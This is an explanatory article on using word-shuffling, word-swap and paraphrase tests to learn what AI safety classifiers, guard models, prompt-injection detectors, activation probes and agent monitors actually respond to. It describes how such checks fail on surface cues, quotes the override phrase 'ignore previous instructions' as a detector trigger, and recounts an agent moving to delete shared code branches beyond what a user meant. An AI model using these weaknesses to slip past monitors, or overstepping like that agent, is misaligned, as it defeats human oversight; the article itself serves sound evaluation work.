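# Shuffling and scrambling tests of what safety classifiers rely on

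## What could a safety classifier be responding to, besides harm?

A safety classifier labels an input, an output or a course of action as harmful or harmless. Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these classifiers to block dangerous requests, withhold dangerous answers, or stop an automated agent before it deletes the wrong files. Developers judge them mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled examples. A high score means that the classifier's verdicts match the labels, but it does not show what the verdicts depend on. Harmful texts tend to share certain words, phrasings and sources, and a classifier that relied on any of these could score well without responding to harm.

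Shuffling and scrambling tests are one way to find out what a safety classifier responds to. A researcher destroys one kind of information in the input, such as word order, and checks whether the verdict changes. Few researchers have done this to safety classifiers directly, so much of the evidence comes from closely related tests.

### Four kinds of safety classifier

Content filters check the text that enters or leaves a model. The crudest are lists of banned phrases. Many current ones are guard models, which are language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta that checks both user prompts and model responses against a list of harms. If a user asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog, the guard model returns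 "unsafe" and the user gets a stock refusal.

Judging whether a prompt is harmful is a different task from judging whether a response is. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared the two kinds of label on 41,944 prompt-response pairs and found that they agreed on 50.46%, about what chance would give. On 1,050 pairs that people had checked, agreement was still only 62.8%. A harmful request often gets a harmless answer, so we can't say whether a classifier detects harm without specifying whether we mean harm in the prompt or in the response.

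Jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors look for attempts to subvert a model. A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to get past the model's safety training, and a prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that the model will read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a prompt-injection detector inside Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The detector scans each file and web page that the agent fetches and attaches a warning if it contains something like "ignore previous instructions". *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), explains that such defences can be placed before, inside or after the model.

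An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since deployed such probes on its Gemini models. Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimated that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than a separate language-model classifier.

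Finally, a monitor is a safety classifier that checks another AI system while it works. Claude Code has one too, which Anthropic made the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a code project), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server. The monitor would block that, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

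### Two tests of understanding

By a workable definition, a classifier "understands" harm if its verdict changes when a small change in wording changes the harm, and stays the same when only the wording changes.

A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program written in Python, a programming language. If "Python process" is changed to "person", the question is about murder, though most of the words are the same. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions with alarming vocabulary and 200 harmful counterparts made by small edits. It tests whether chat models refuse, which is slightly different from testing whether a separate filter flags the question. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully complied with none of the harmful questions, but it also fully refused 38% of the harmless ones and partly refused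 another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions and partly refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to particular words.

Those models are old, but newer ones show the same effect. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that models refused and replaced a single word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points, so the mere act of editing a prompt does not explain the drop.

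Both tests were used earlier in language research. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test items so that the right answer changed. Across ten datasets, performance dropped by up to 25%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls the complementary check an invariance test, in which an irrelevant change should leave the output the same. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a program rates the tweet as positive, but one commercial product failed 20.8% of such tests.

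Guard models fail invariance tests as well. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report a guard model that gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Across six guard models, at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict for under 1% of the responses confidently scored as safe, but for 36% to 75% of those confidently scored as unsafe. A small language model wrote and vetted the paraphrases, so some of the flips may reflect real changes of meaning.

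For a monitor of actions, the wording may be the same in harmful and harmless cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that the same upload of code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. A monitor given only the command cannot get both cases right, so Anthropic's monitor checks the destination.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. Gardner and colleagues say their own method has only "negative predictive power". It can show that a model's rule is wrong near a given example, but it cannot show that the rule is right, because nobody can write out every nearby example.

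### Surface cues and shortcuts

A surface cue is a feature, such as a word, phrase or format, that correlates with the label in the data without making the content harmful. A shortcut is a decision rule built on surface cues. It works on the benchmark but fails when the cues no longer correlate with the label.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but when the shapes moved to other corners its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position rather than shape. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, or over a third rule that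 would also have worked, counting white pixels (moons are smaller). The same problem occurs with photographs. If most cows in a collection stand on grass, detecting grass is a decent way to label cows, but it fails for a cow on a beach.

Safety data can also contain misleading cues, such as refusal phrases. To train a guard model on responses, developers need both harmless and harmful answers to harmful prompts. They often get the harmless ones from well-behaved models, which tend to refuse. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited two such training sets and found that, among answers to harmful prompts, refusal phrases appeared almost only under the "unharmful" label. A guard model trained on this data could learn to label an answer harmless because it contains an apology.

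Words typical of attacks are another cue. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) used 61 harmless samples to test models trained to resist prompt injection. Models trained with the StruQ method refused about 70% of them, including documentation that began "To ignore whitespace differences in git diff", apparently because of the word "ignore". Models trained with a second method, SecAlign, refused only 3.3% to 6.7% of ordinary text with trigger words, but still refused 45% to 65% when the text was also about security. They used the same shortcut in fewer contexts, and a test with only everyday sentences would have missed it.

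Alarming words don't always make a filter flag a prompt. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), most guard models flagged few or none of a set of harmless prompts containing injection-style trigger words. The worst of them, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three.

Benchmark labels can also follow a prompt's wording rather than its meaning. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists prompts whose official labels look doubtful, including one marked harmful for the phrase "wipe out the competition". On such a prompt, a classifier is scored as right if it reacts to "wipe out" and wrong if it interprets the idiom correctly.

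### Classifiers that only count words

A simple way to see how far vocabulary alone can go is to build a classifier that has nothing else. A bag-of-words classifier takes as input which words occur in a text and how often, but not their order. In its usual form it learns a weight *w* for each word, multiplies the weight by the word's count *c*, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*

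where *b* is a constant. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling a sentence leaves this score exactly as it was.

TF-IDF, a common refinement, multiplies a word's frequency in the text by the logarithm of *N*/*d*, where *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *d* is the number that contain the word. "How" appears in nearly every question, so its weight is near zero, while a rarer word such as "kill" gets a high weight. An n-gram classifier counts runs of *n* neighbouring words, so with *n* = 2 the Python question yields "kill a", "a Python" and "Python process". These pairs capture a little local word order, most of which shuffling would destroy.

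In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained n-gram classifiers to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. These simple classifiers reached accuracies between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95, while activation probes on the same data scored above 0.98. Vocabulary is therefore enough to solve those datasets, but the probes may not rely on it, since two different rules can produce the same score, as in the stars and moons example.

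McKenzie and colleagues used a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, to clean their training data. They had asked a language model to write examples of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, and the examples often contained words, such as "minor" and "trivial", that gave away the label. They used the classifier to find the samples dominated by such words, and removed them.

### What the scores mean

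Most classifiers output a number, and an operator picks a threshold above which the system flags an item. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that are missed. Lowering one usually raises the other. Anthropic reported that its monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and a false-negative rate of 17% on 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted.

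AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most of its targets when the false-positive rate is kept low. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, their probes caught at most 43% of high-stakes conversations. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, a probe that caught 43% would flag 43 of the 100 high-stakes conversations in every 100,000 and raise 999 false alarms.

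All of these numbers also depend on where the test items come from. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test parts, so both parts contain the same surface cues. Out-of-distribution testing uses items from a different source or in a different style. One of the probes that Wang and colleagues trained was 99.6% accurate on held-out prompts from its training sources, but it recognised only 34.2% of the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts not used in its training. Kramár and colleagues draw all their test sets from outside the training distribution and include "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks. A sharp drop in performance on new data strongly suggests that a classifier relied on a shortcut, but it doesn't show which cue was responsible.

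### Removing one thing at a time

An ablation can narrow down what a classifier is responding to by removing or destroying one kind of information in the input and leaving the rest alone. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on that information. A changed verdict means either that the information mattered or that the altered text is odd enough to disrupt the classifier, and ruling out the second explanation takes further controls.

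There are three common ways to alter a sentence. Suppose a filter wrongly flags "How do I kill a Python process?"

| Alteration | Result | What it keeps | What it removes | If the flag stays, this rules out | If the flag goes, this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words | "process a I kill how Python do" | Vocabulary | Word order | that the flag needed word order | a pure bag-of-words rule |
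| Swap the key word | "How do I pause a Python process?" | Template and order | The alarming word | that the flag needed "kill" | that the template was enough |
| Paraphrase | "What command will end a running Python script?" | Meaning | The alarming word and the template | that the flag needed "kill" or the template | that the meaning was enough |

The results are more informative in combination. If the classifier still flags the prompt after shuffling, but not after the swap or the paraphrase, that suggests it is responding to the word "kill". If it flags the prompt after the swap, but not after the other two changes, that suggests it is responding to the template, "How do I … a …". If it flags all three versions, the remaining candidates include "Python", which appears in each.

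Swapping the harmful part of a prompt for something harmless should change a classifier's verdict. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts this way, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A classifier that still flags the bread prompt fails the first test of understanding. A paraphrase keeps the harm, so a classifier that changes its correct verdict fails the second test. The right label for a dangerous request with its words shuffled isn't obvious. A reader could often still guess what the writer wanted, so a cautious filter might be right to flag it.

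## How does a word-shuffling test work, and what did it show about language models?

The word-shuffling test comes from research on ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In *Out of Order* (2020), Pham, Bui and colleagues ran one of the more thorough early versions on BERT and two of its descendants, small language models that were then the usual basis for text classifiers. Those models are now outdated, but the procedure has changed little and works on safety classifiers without modification.

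### The procedure

The researcher needs a trained classifier and a labelled test set, but no access to the classifier's inner workings. The steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the intact texts and keep only the ones it labels correctly.
2. Drop items at random from the larger class until both classes are the same size.
3. Split each text at the spaces and put the words in a random order, leaving the final punctuation mark in place. If the new order happens to match the old one, draw again.
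4. Give each shuffled text the label of its original.
5. Run the classifier on the shuffled texts. Record its accuracy and its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own verdict.
6. Repeat with new random orders and average the results. Pham and colleagues used ten.

Step 1 makes accuracy on the intact texts 100%, so any fall comes from the shuffling. Step 2 sets chance accuracy at 50%. Without it, a classifier that called every scrambled text harmless would still score 95% on a collection that was 95% harmless. The shuffling is repeated because some random orders do more damage than others. "How do I kill a Python process?" could become "a Python process I kill How do?", which is still quite readable, or "process a I kill How Python do?", which is less so.

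A researcher can also shuffle blocks of neighbouring words. With blocks of three, the same question might become "process kill a Python How do I?", which keeps "kill a Python" intact. Researchers call shuffles of one-, two- and three-word blocks 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram shuffles. If accuracy drops when single words are shuffled but recovers with blocks of two or three, the classifier was relying more on short phrases such as "not good" than on the order of the whole sentence.

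### Sensitivity on six tasks

Pham and colleagues took their tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding on which models had overtaken the human baseline in 2019. For each of the six tasks with two possible answers, they fine-tuned one classifier each from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT and averaged the results. When an item consisted of two texts, they shuffled the words in one sentence and left the other text intact.

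They summarised each result in a word-order sensitivity score:

*s* = (100 − *p*) / (100 − *b*)

Here *p* is the accuracy on shuffled text and *b* is the accuracy of random guessing, both in per cent. With two balanced classes, *b* is 50, so the score is (100 − *p*)/50. It is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if it reduces accuracy to chance.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy, single words shuffled | Score, single words | Score, two-word blocks | Score, three-word blocks |
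|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.69% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| RTE | Does a text imply a given sentence? | 75.69% | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.19% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.89% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 84.04% | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| QNLI | Does a text answer a question? | 89.42% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

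For RTE, the formula gives (100 − 75.69)/50 = 0.486, which rounds to the 0.49 in the table.

On tasks other than CoLA, the classifiers kept 75% to 90% of their correct classifications when the words of a sentence were randomly shuffled. Their confidence fell by only about two percentage points on average. On film reviews, it fell from 0.99 to 0.96.

The CoLA classifiers correctly labelled nearly every scrambled sentence ungrammatical. They scored only about 50% because accuracy was measured against the original labels, and half the items were originally labelled ungrammatical. The result shows that these models could detect word order. They started from the same three pretrained models as the other classifiers and differed only in their fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning to spot bad grammar made a model very sensitive to word order, while fine-tuning to rate film reviews did not.

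In judging the other five results, Pham and colleagues seem to set too strict a standard for some tasks. They argue that a system that truly understood language would reject a scrambled sentence or, if it couldn't, guess. But readers can tell that "the film thrilling performances are 's" comes from a favourable review, and Pham and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people often cope with scrambled sentences.

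The results of their noun-swap test are harder to dismiss. They swapped two nouns in a sentence instead of scrambling it, so that "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The new question is still grammatical but has a different meaning. The QQP classifiers, which were built to judge whether two questions have the same meaning, still gave the same answer after the swap in 86.90% of cases.

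### What the classifiers used instead of order

When classifying film reviews, a RoBERTa model relied mostly on single words. Pham and colleagues took reviews that the model labelled correctly under five different shuffles. They found the most important word in each using LIME, a tool that hides words at random and measures how much the classifier's confidence drops. A dictionary of positive and negative terms contained 300 of these words. All 174 reviews with a positive top word were positive, and 119 of the 126 with a negative top word were negative. A classifier can therefore do well on such reviews by using a single word, such as "thrilling".

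On tasks with two texts, the classifiers instead matched words across the texts. One QNLI example pairs a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions with a sentence saying that Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964. The classifier accepted the sentence as an answer, and still did when the question was shuffled to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

Pham and colleagues traced this matching to particular parts of the network. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, components that link each word to other words in the input. In the QNLI classifier, 15 of them linked similar words in the question and the answer wherever they appeared. Switching off those 15 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.54%, about halfway to chance, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 96.96%. This is stronger evidence than the shuffling result alone because it identifies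 a mechanism and shows that the classifier's predictions depended on it.

Word matching fails when two texts share their words but differ in meaning. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) gives the example of "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". The paper's RoBERTa model, trained on a few dozen examples, classified the first as implying the second. On a collection of sentence pairs with heavily overlapping words, the model was right 98.7% of the time when the first sentence implied the second and 7.4% of the time when it did not. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time in both cases.

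Training can change how much a classifier relies on word order. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on each task as usual. Its sensitivity scores rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2, with the score on RTE going from 0.38 to 0.72. Average accuracy on the intact benchmarks hardly changed, rising by about one point on RTE and by 0.14 points or less on three other tasks, and falling by 0.28 points on film reviews. So two classifiers can have nearly the same benchmark score even though one depends on word order twice as much as the other.

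### Confidence on scrambled text

*ShufText* (Taware, Varat and colleagues, 2021) tested whether classifiers are less confident when the input is gibberish. It used much the same procedure on two datasets. One contained film reviews, and the other contained questions that the classifier sorts into six types by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. The paper compared two simple networks trained from scratch with two pretrained models, ULMFiT and a large version of BERT.

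The simple networks kept 92% to 93% of their correct verdicts on shuffled reviews, and BERT kept 83%. On the questions, the simple networks kept 86% and 94%, but BERT kept 67%. BERT was by far the most accurate of the four on intact reviews, so the better classifier here was among the more sensitive to word order. Median confidence on shuffled text stayed above 0.85 for most combinations of model and class, so it was a poor sign that the words were out of order. The main exception was ULMFiT, whose confidence dropped sharply.

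Taware and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a customer who types "bank balance my what is" to a banking chatbot. They accept that showing the balance is the best available guess, but argue that the classifier should not be nearly certain. Their objection is weaker when the words allow only one sensible reading, as they arguably do here. However, if a filter is equally sure of a clear request and a jumble, its operator can't use its confidence to spot odd input.

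In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) later applied the test to sentence encoders, models that turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers. They found that these numbers contained information about word order, but the classifiers trained on them made little use of it.

### How much information survives in the text

A classifier's accuracy on shuffled text depends on what the classifier does and on what information the text still contains. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) studied the second factor by measuring how much of the benefit of earlier text remains after shuffling when a language model predicts the next word.

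They trained one model with 512 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier text, one without them, and one for each kind of shuffle, with the extra tokens scrambled. If *L* is a model's average prediction error, the share of usable information that a shuffle removes is

(*L* shuffled − *L* intact) / (*L* without − *L* intact)

This measure is 0 if the shuffled text helps as much as the intact text, and 1 if it helps no more than having no extra text. Each model had trained on the kind of text it was tested on, so unfamiliarity with scrambled input could not explain the losses.

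| What they did to the earlier text | Information lost, next 256 tokens | Information lost, the 256 after that |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffled three-word blocks across the whole text | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffled three-word blocks within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffled the words inside each three-word block | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffled whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
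| Replaced it with still earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

The model's performance dropped only slightly when three neighbouring words were shuffled, but a good deal when words from different sentences were mixed together. The last row rules out the explanation that the model uses earlier text only to identify the topic. Other text on the same topic was a poor substitute for the real passage, and over the next 256 tokens it was worse than the real passage with all its words shuffled.

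Fully shuffling the words within sentences removed 55% of the usable information in more distant context, although the abstract gives a figure of less than 15% for shuffling within sentences. All these percentages are shares of a small benefit, because lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by only about 4%.

### How current models read scrambled text

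The early classifiers were all trained for their task on labelled examples. Current language models are trained on far more text and can usually do such tasks from an instruction alone. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) repeated the test on recent models, including Qwen3.8, OLMo 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and on the older GPT-4o.

They compared two benchmarks of the same task. In both, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, the older benchmark, the wording of the hypothesis often reveals the answer. For instance, words such as "not" and "never" are common in contradictions. For ANLI, annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, which left fewer such cues.

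The measure was the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that remained after shuffling. For a model with perfect accuracy on the intact texts, this equals 1 minus the sensitivity score of Pham and colleagues. But the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled both texts and did not restrict the test to items the model had got right.

Shuffling single words left six models with 32% to 52% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 2% to 26% on ANLI. Shuffling three-word blocks left them with 50% to 72% on MNLI and 19% to 44% on ANLI. The two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both kept 52% on MNLI and 2% on ANLI when single words were shuffled. Judged by MNLI, OLMo seems to need only vocabulary about half the time, but judged by ANLI, it seems to depend almost completely on word order. A sensitivity score therefore describes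 a model on a particular benchmark, and it can reflect the benchmark as much as the model.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether the models had simply memorised MNLI, which has been on the web for years. They built 368 new items from text written after 1 September 2026, some imitating MNLI's style and others avoiding its known cues, and deleted all the nouns instead of shuffling the words. All eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. None of the models could have seen these items before, so the cues are a better explanation than memory. With the text intact, the same models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right, so they could also draw the inference without those cues.

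Damaged text also pushed the models towards a single answer, which matters when scoring the test. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items, up from 52%. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for the drift towards one answer, the figure was 49%.

Longer texts tolerate more scrambling, at least when they are full of relevant detail. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write out its reasoning on a multiple-choice question, then gave that reasoning, intact or shuffled, to a model that had to pick the answer. In one set-up with 1,500 questions, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it intact. Shuffling all the words still preserved more than half of that gain, with accuracy at 69.6%. When blocks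 of three words were shuffled instead, accuracy was 78.3%.

When Wang and Wei shuffled the question instead, the model needed much longer intact blocks to recover. A model's tolerance of scrambling therefore depends on which text is scrambled. A page of reasoning mentions the important facts in many places, while a question may depend on a single phrase. By analogy, shuffling should disrupt a filter more on a one-line request than on a long answer, but that is a guess based on a different task.

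The effect of shuffling also depends on the kind of content. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave three models their own reasoning with the words shuffled and made them answer immediately. On competition mathematics, accuracy barely changed for OLMo 3.1 (78.0% to 77.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (88.7% to 89.7%), but fell from 91.3% to 62.2% for GPT-OSS. On programming problems, accuracy fell sharply for all three, and OLMo 3.1 dropped from 55.9% to 0.3%. A program has to be written in the right order, whereas the answer to one of these mathematics problems is a single number that usually appears somewhere in the reasoning. When Chen and colleagues hid the digits, accuracy on the mathematics fell to zero, so much of the apparent robustness comes from the models' ability to find a number among the shuffled words.

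Language models can handle shuffled text only if the words stay whole. The models process text as tokens, many of which are fragments of words, and when Chen and colleagues shuffled the tokens, accuracy on the mathematics fell to between 1% and 16%. A different test scrambles the letters inside each word. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that language models can partly reconstruct such words, though less well as the scrambling increases, and that they rely mainly on the word's form to do so.

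### A worked example with a filter

Suppose a company tests its prompt filter on 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The filter labels 940 correctly, 470 from each class, so its accuracy on unshuffled prompts is 94%. The company then shuffles the words of each of those 940 prompts ten times. On average, the filter still labels 846 of them correctly, or 90%. The sensitivity score is (100 − 90)/50 = 0.20, about the same as for QNLI.

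The filter could therefore give the same classification without the original word order for nine in ten of the prompts it had classified correctly. This makes the benchmark a weak test of anything that depends on word order.

The filter may still use word order when it reads an intact prompt. When it reads a scrambled one, it may be inferring the likely order from the shuffled words. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) take this possibility seriously in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* The score also doesn't predict how the filter would judge "Tell me how to store bleach, not how to make chlorine gas" and "Tell me how to make chlorine gas, not how to store bleach". The two prompts contain the same words, but only the second is dangerous. A bag-of-words filter has to give both the same verdict, but a filter with a score of 0.20 might well get both right. The company would have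 to test such pairs directly to find out.

The company should also look at the two classes separately. Suppose the filter still flags 465 of the 470 harmful prompts after shuffling, but passes only 381 of the 470 harmless ones. Of the 94 verdicts that changed, 89 went from harmless to harmful. The filter may be flagging text because it is jumbled, which would be reasonable, since attackers do disguise their requests. In that case the 0.20 mostly measures the filter's response to jumbled text. A filter that flagged every scrambled prompt would score a perfect 1, as the grammar classifiers nearly did, even if word order had no effect on its verdicts on normal text.

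AUROC helps separate these effects because it does not depend on the threshold. On the 940 intact prompts it is 1, since every harmful prompt scored above the threshold and every harmless one below it. If it were still 0.98 after shuffling, harmful prompts would still nearly always score above harmless ones, and a higher threshold would restore many of the correct verdicts lost to shuffling.

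## When does a shuffling result mislead, and which controls help?

A filter that gives the same verdict on nine in ten prompts after their words are shuffled may not use word order. The same result can also occur if the filter infers the original order from the words, if it uses order that the shuffle left intact, or if the benchmark is one of those where order doesn't matter. A filter that changes many of its verdicts is no easier to interpret, since it may only be reacting to gibberish. Researchers can check most of these explanations, but each needs its own control.

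### The words can give the order away

People and language models can often rebuild a scrambled sentence. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, wrote a program that does this with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The program starts from a random order, cuts the sentence in a few places and rearranges the pieces. It keeps the new order if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability, and repeats until it finds no further improvement.

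They then fine-tuned BERT on ordinary text for the GLUE tasks and tested it on each item in its original order, in a random order, and in the order the program had inferred.

| Task | Accuracy, original order | Random order | Inferred order | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% | 76% |
| QNLI | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 73% |
| RTE | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 100% |
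| QQP | 87.3% | 72.3% | 84.4% | 81% |
| MRPC | 83.6% | 73.1% | 81.0% | 75% |
| SST-2 | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% | 47% |

The program used only the bag of words, so the accuracy it restored came from information that shuffling had not removed. On most of these tasks, BERT lost accuracy mainly because it handled scrambled text badly, and less because the text no longer contained the answer. Whitammer and colleagues conclude that bags of words explain at least 94% of the accuracy on such tasks, but that figure includes the accuracy that guessing would achieve. On the film reviews in SST-2, 86% of the accuracy above 50% remained.

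In another test, GPT-2 received the earlier part of a text in order and the last seven tokens as an unordered bag. It assigned the true order the highest probability of all 5,040 possible orders 83% of the time. Current guard models build on much stronger language models, which can probably recover more of the order without a separate program. A filter can therefore have a low sensitivity score even if it relies heavily on order, because it may restore the order first.

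A model that reorders scrambled words restores the most likely order, which may not be the one the writer used. One program turned a sentence about an essay by Mao that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin into one about an essay by Marx and Lenin that furthered a thesis of Mao's. A filter that repaired scrambled prompts this way would do well on typical requests but fail on an unusual one that is dangerous because of who does what to whom.

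Pairs of prompts with the same words but opposite labels, like the two about bleach and chlorine gas, avoid this problem. A filter that labels both intact prompts correctly must have used word order.

Having a language model put the shuffled words back in a plausible order is also a useful control. If a filter's accuracy drops on shuffled prompts but recovers on the reordered ones, the filter was having trouble with the scrambling.

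### Order can leak through the shuffle

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues pre-trained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia articles after shuffling the words in every sentence. Pre-training is the long first round of training on general text. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary text for each task. On average, it scored only 3.3 points lower than a copy pre-trained on unshuffled text. Even on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs meant to require word order, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the normal copy. The researchers concluded that the model's success comes mostly from learning which words occur together.

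One result from Sinha and colleagues suggests that their shuffled text still held some information about word order. A transformer such as RoBERTa learns where each token stands from position embeddings, which are numbers added to the token's representation. When the researchers removed these embeddings, the model's score on PAWS fell to 57.2%, even though it had trained on text in its normal order. The model trained on shuffled text did better, which it should not have done if shuffling had destroyed all the information in word positions.

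Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, examined the same models and found that they had learned something about word order after all. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's representations of two words, which came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled one, and 50% for the one without position embeddings.

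They traced the information to three leaks:

- **Word fragments.** Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words and split them into tokens afterwards. The fragments of a long word therefore stayed together and in order, which taught the model that neighbouring positions are related.
- **Surviving neighbours.** Some words end up next to their original neighbours by chance. In a uniform shuffle of *n* different words, each original pair of neighbours survives with probability 1/*n*. A six-word prompt keeps a sixth of its pairs on average, while a sixty-word prompt keeps a sixtieth.
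- **Sentence length.** Some words are typical of short sentences and others of long ones, so vocabulary carries a little information about position. The trace vanished when the researchers shuffled tokens across the whole collection. It came back when they drew random words from one distribution for short sentences and another for long ones.

They also tried harder tasks. The shuffled model lost only 1.75 points on average on two of them, but 8.1 on the others. Its score fell from 73.5 to 61.1 on ReCoRD, a reading test whose makers had filtered out questions that a model could solve by word association. So the small gap that Sinha and colleagues reported depended partly on their choice of tasks, as they had said it might.

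Word pairs that stay adjacent after shuffling matter most when testing a prompt filter, because prompts are often short and a phrase such as "kill a" may survive. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) redraw each shuffle until no original pair of neighbours remains. This takes few redraws, since more than a third of random orders meet the condition. Shuffling tokens instead of words also scrambles the order of fragments within words, but it breaks up the vocabulary that the test was supposed to preserve.

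### Scrambled text may have no right label

The usual procedure gives each shuffled text the label of its original. Gupta and colleagues object that a text made incomprehensible by shuffling has no label. They asked crowd workers whether sentences were comprehensible, and the majority answer was no for 94.2% of the shuffled sentences and 7.8% of the untouched ones. A fine-tuned RoBERTa still kept 79% to 88% of its predictions on shuffled text, depending on the task. Like Pham and colleagues, they think a reliable model should only guess at such input, with little confidence.

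However, the crowd workers were not asked to choose a label, and a scrambled film review can still be recognisably favourable. A better control is to ask people to label the shuffled prompts. If they mostly recover the original label, it is not an error for a filter to do the same. Prompts on which people disagree should not count for or against the filter.

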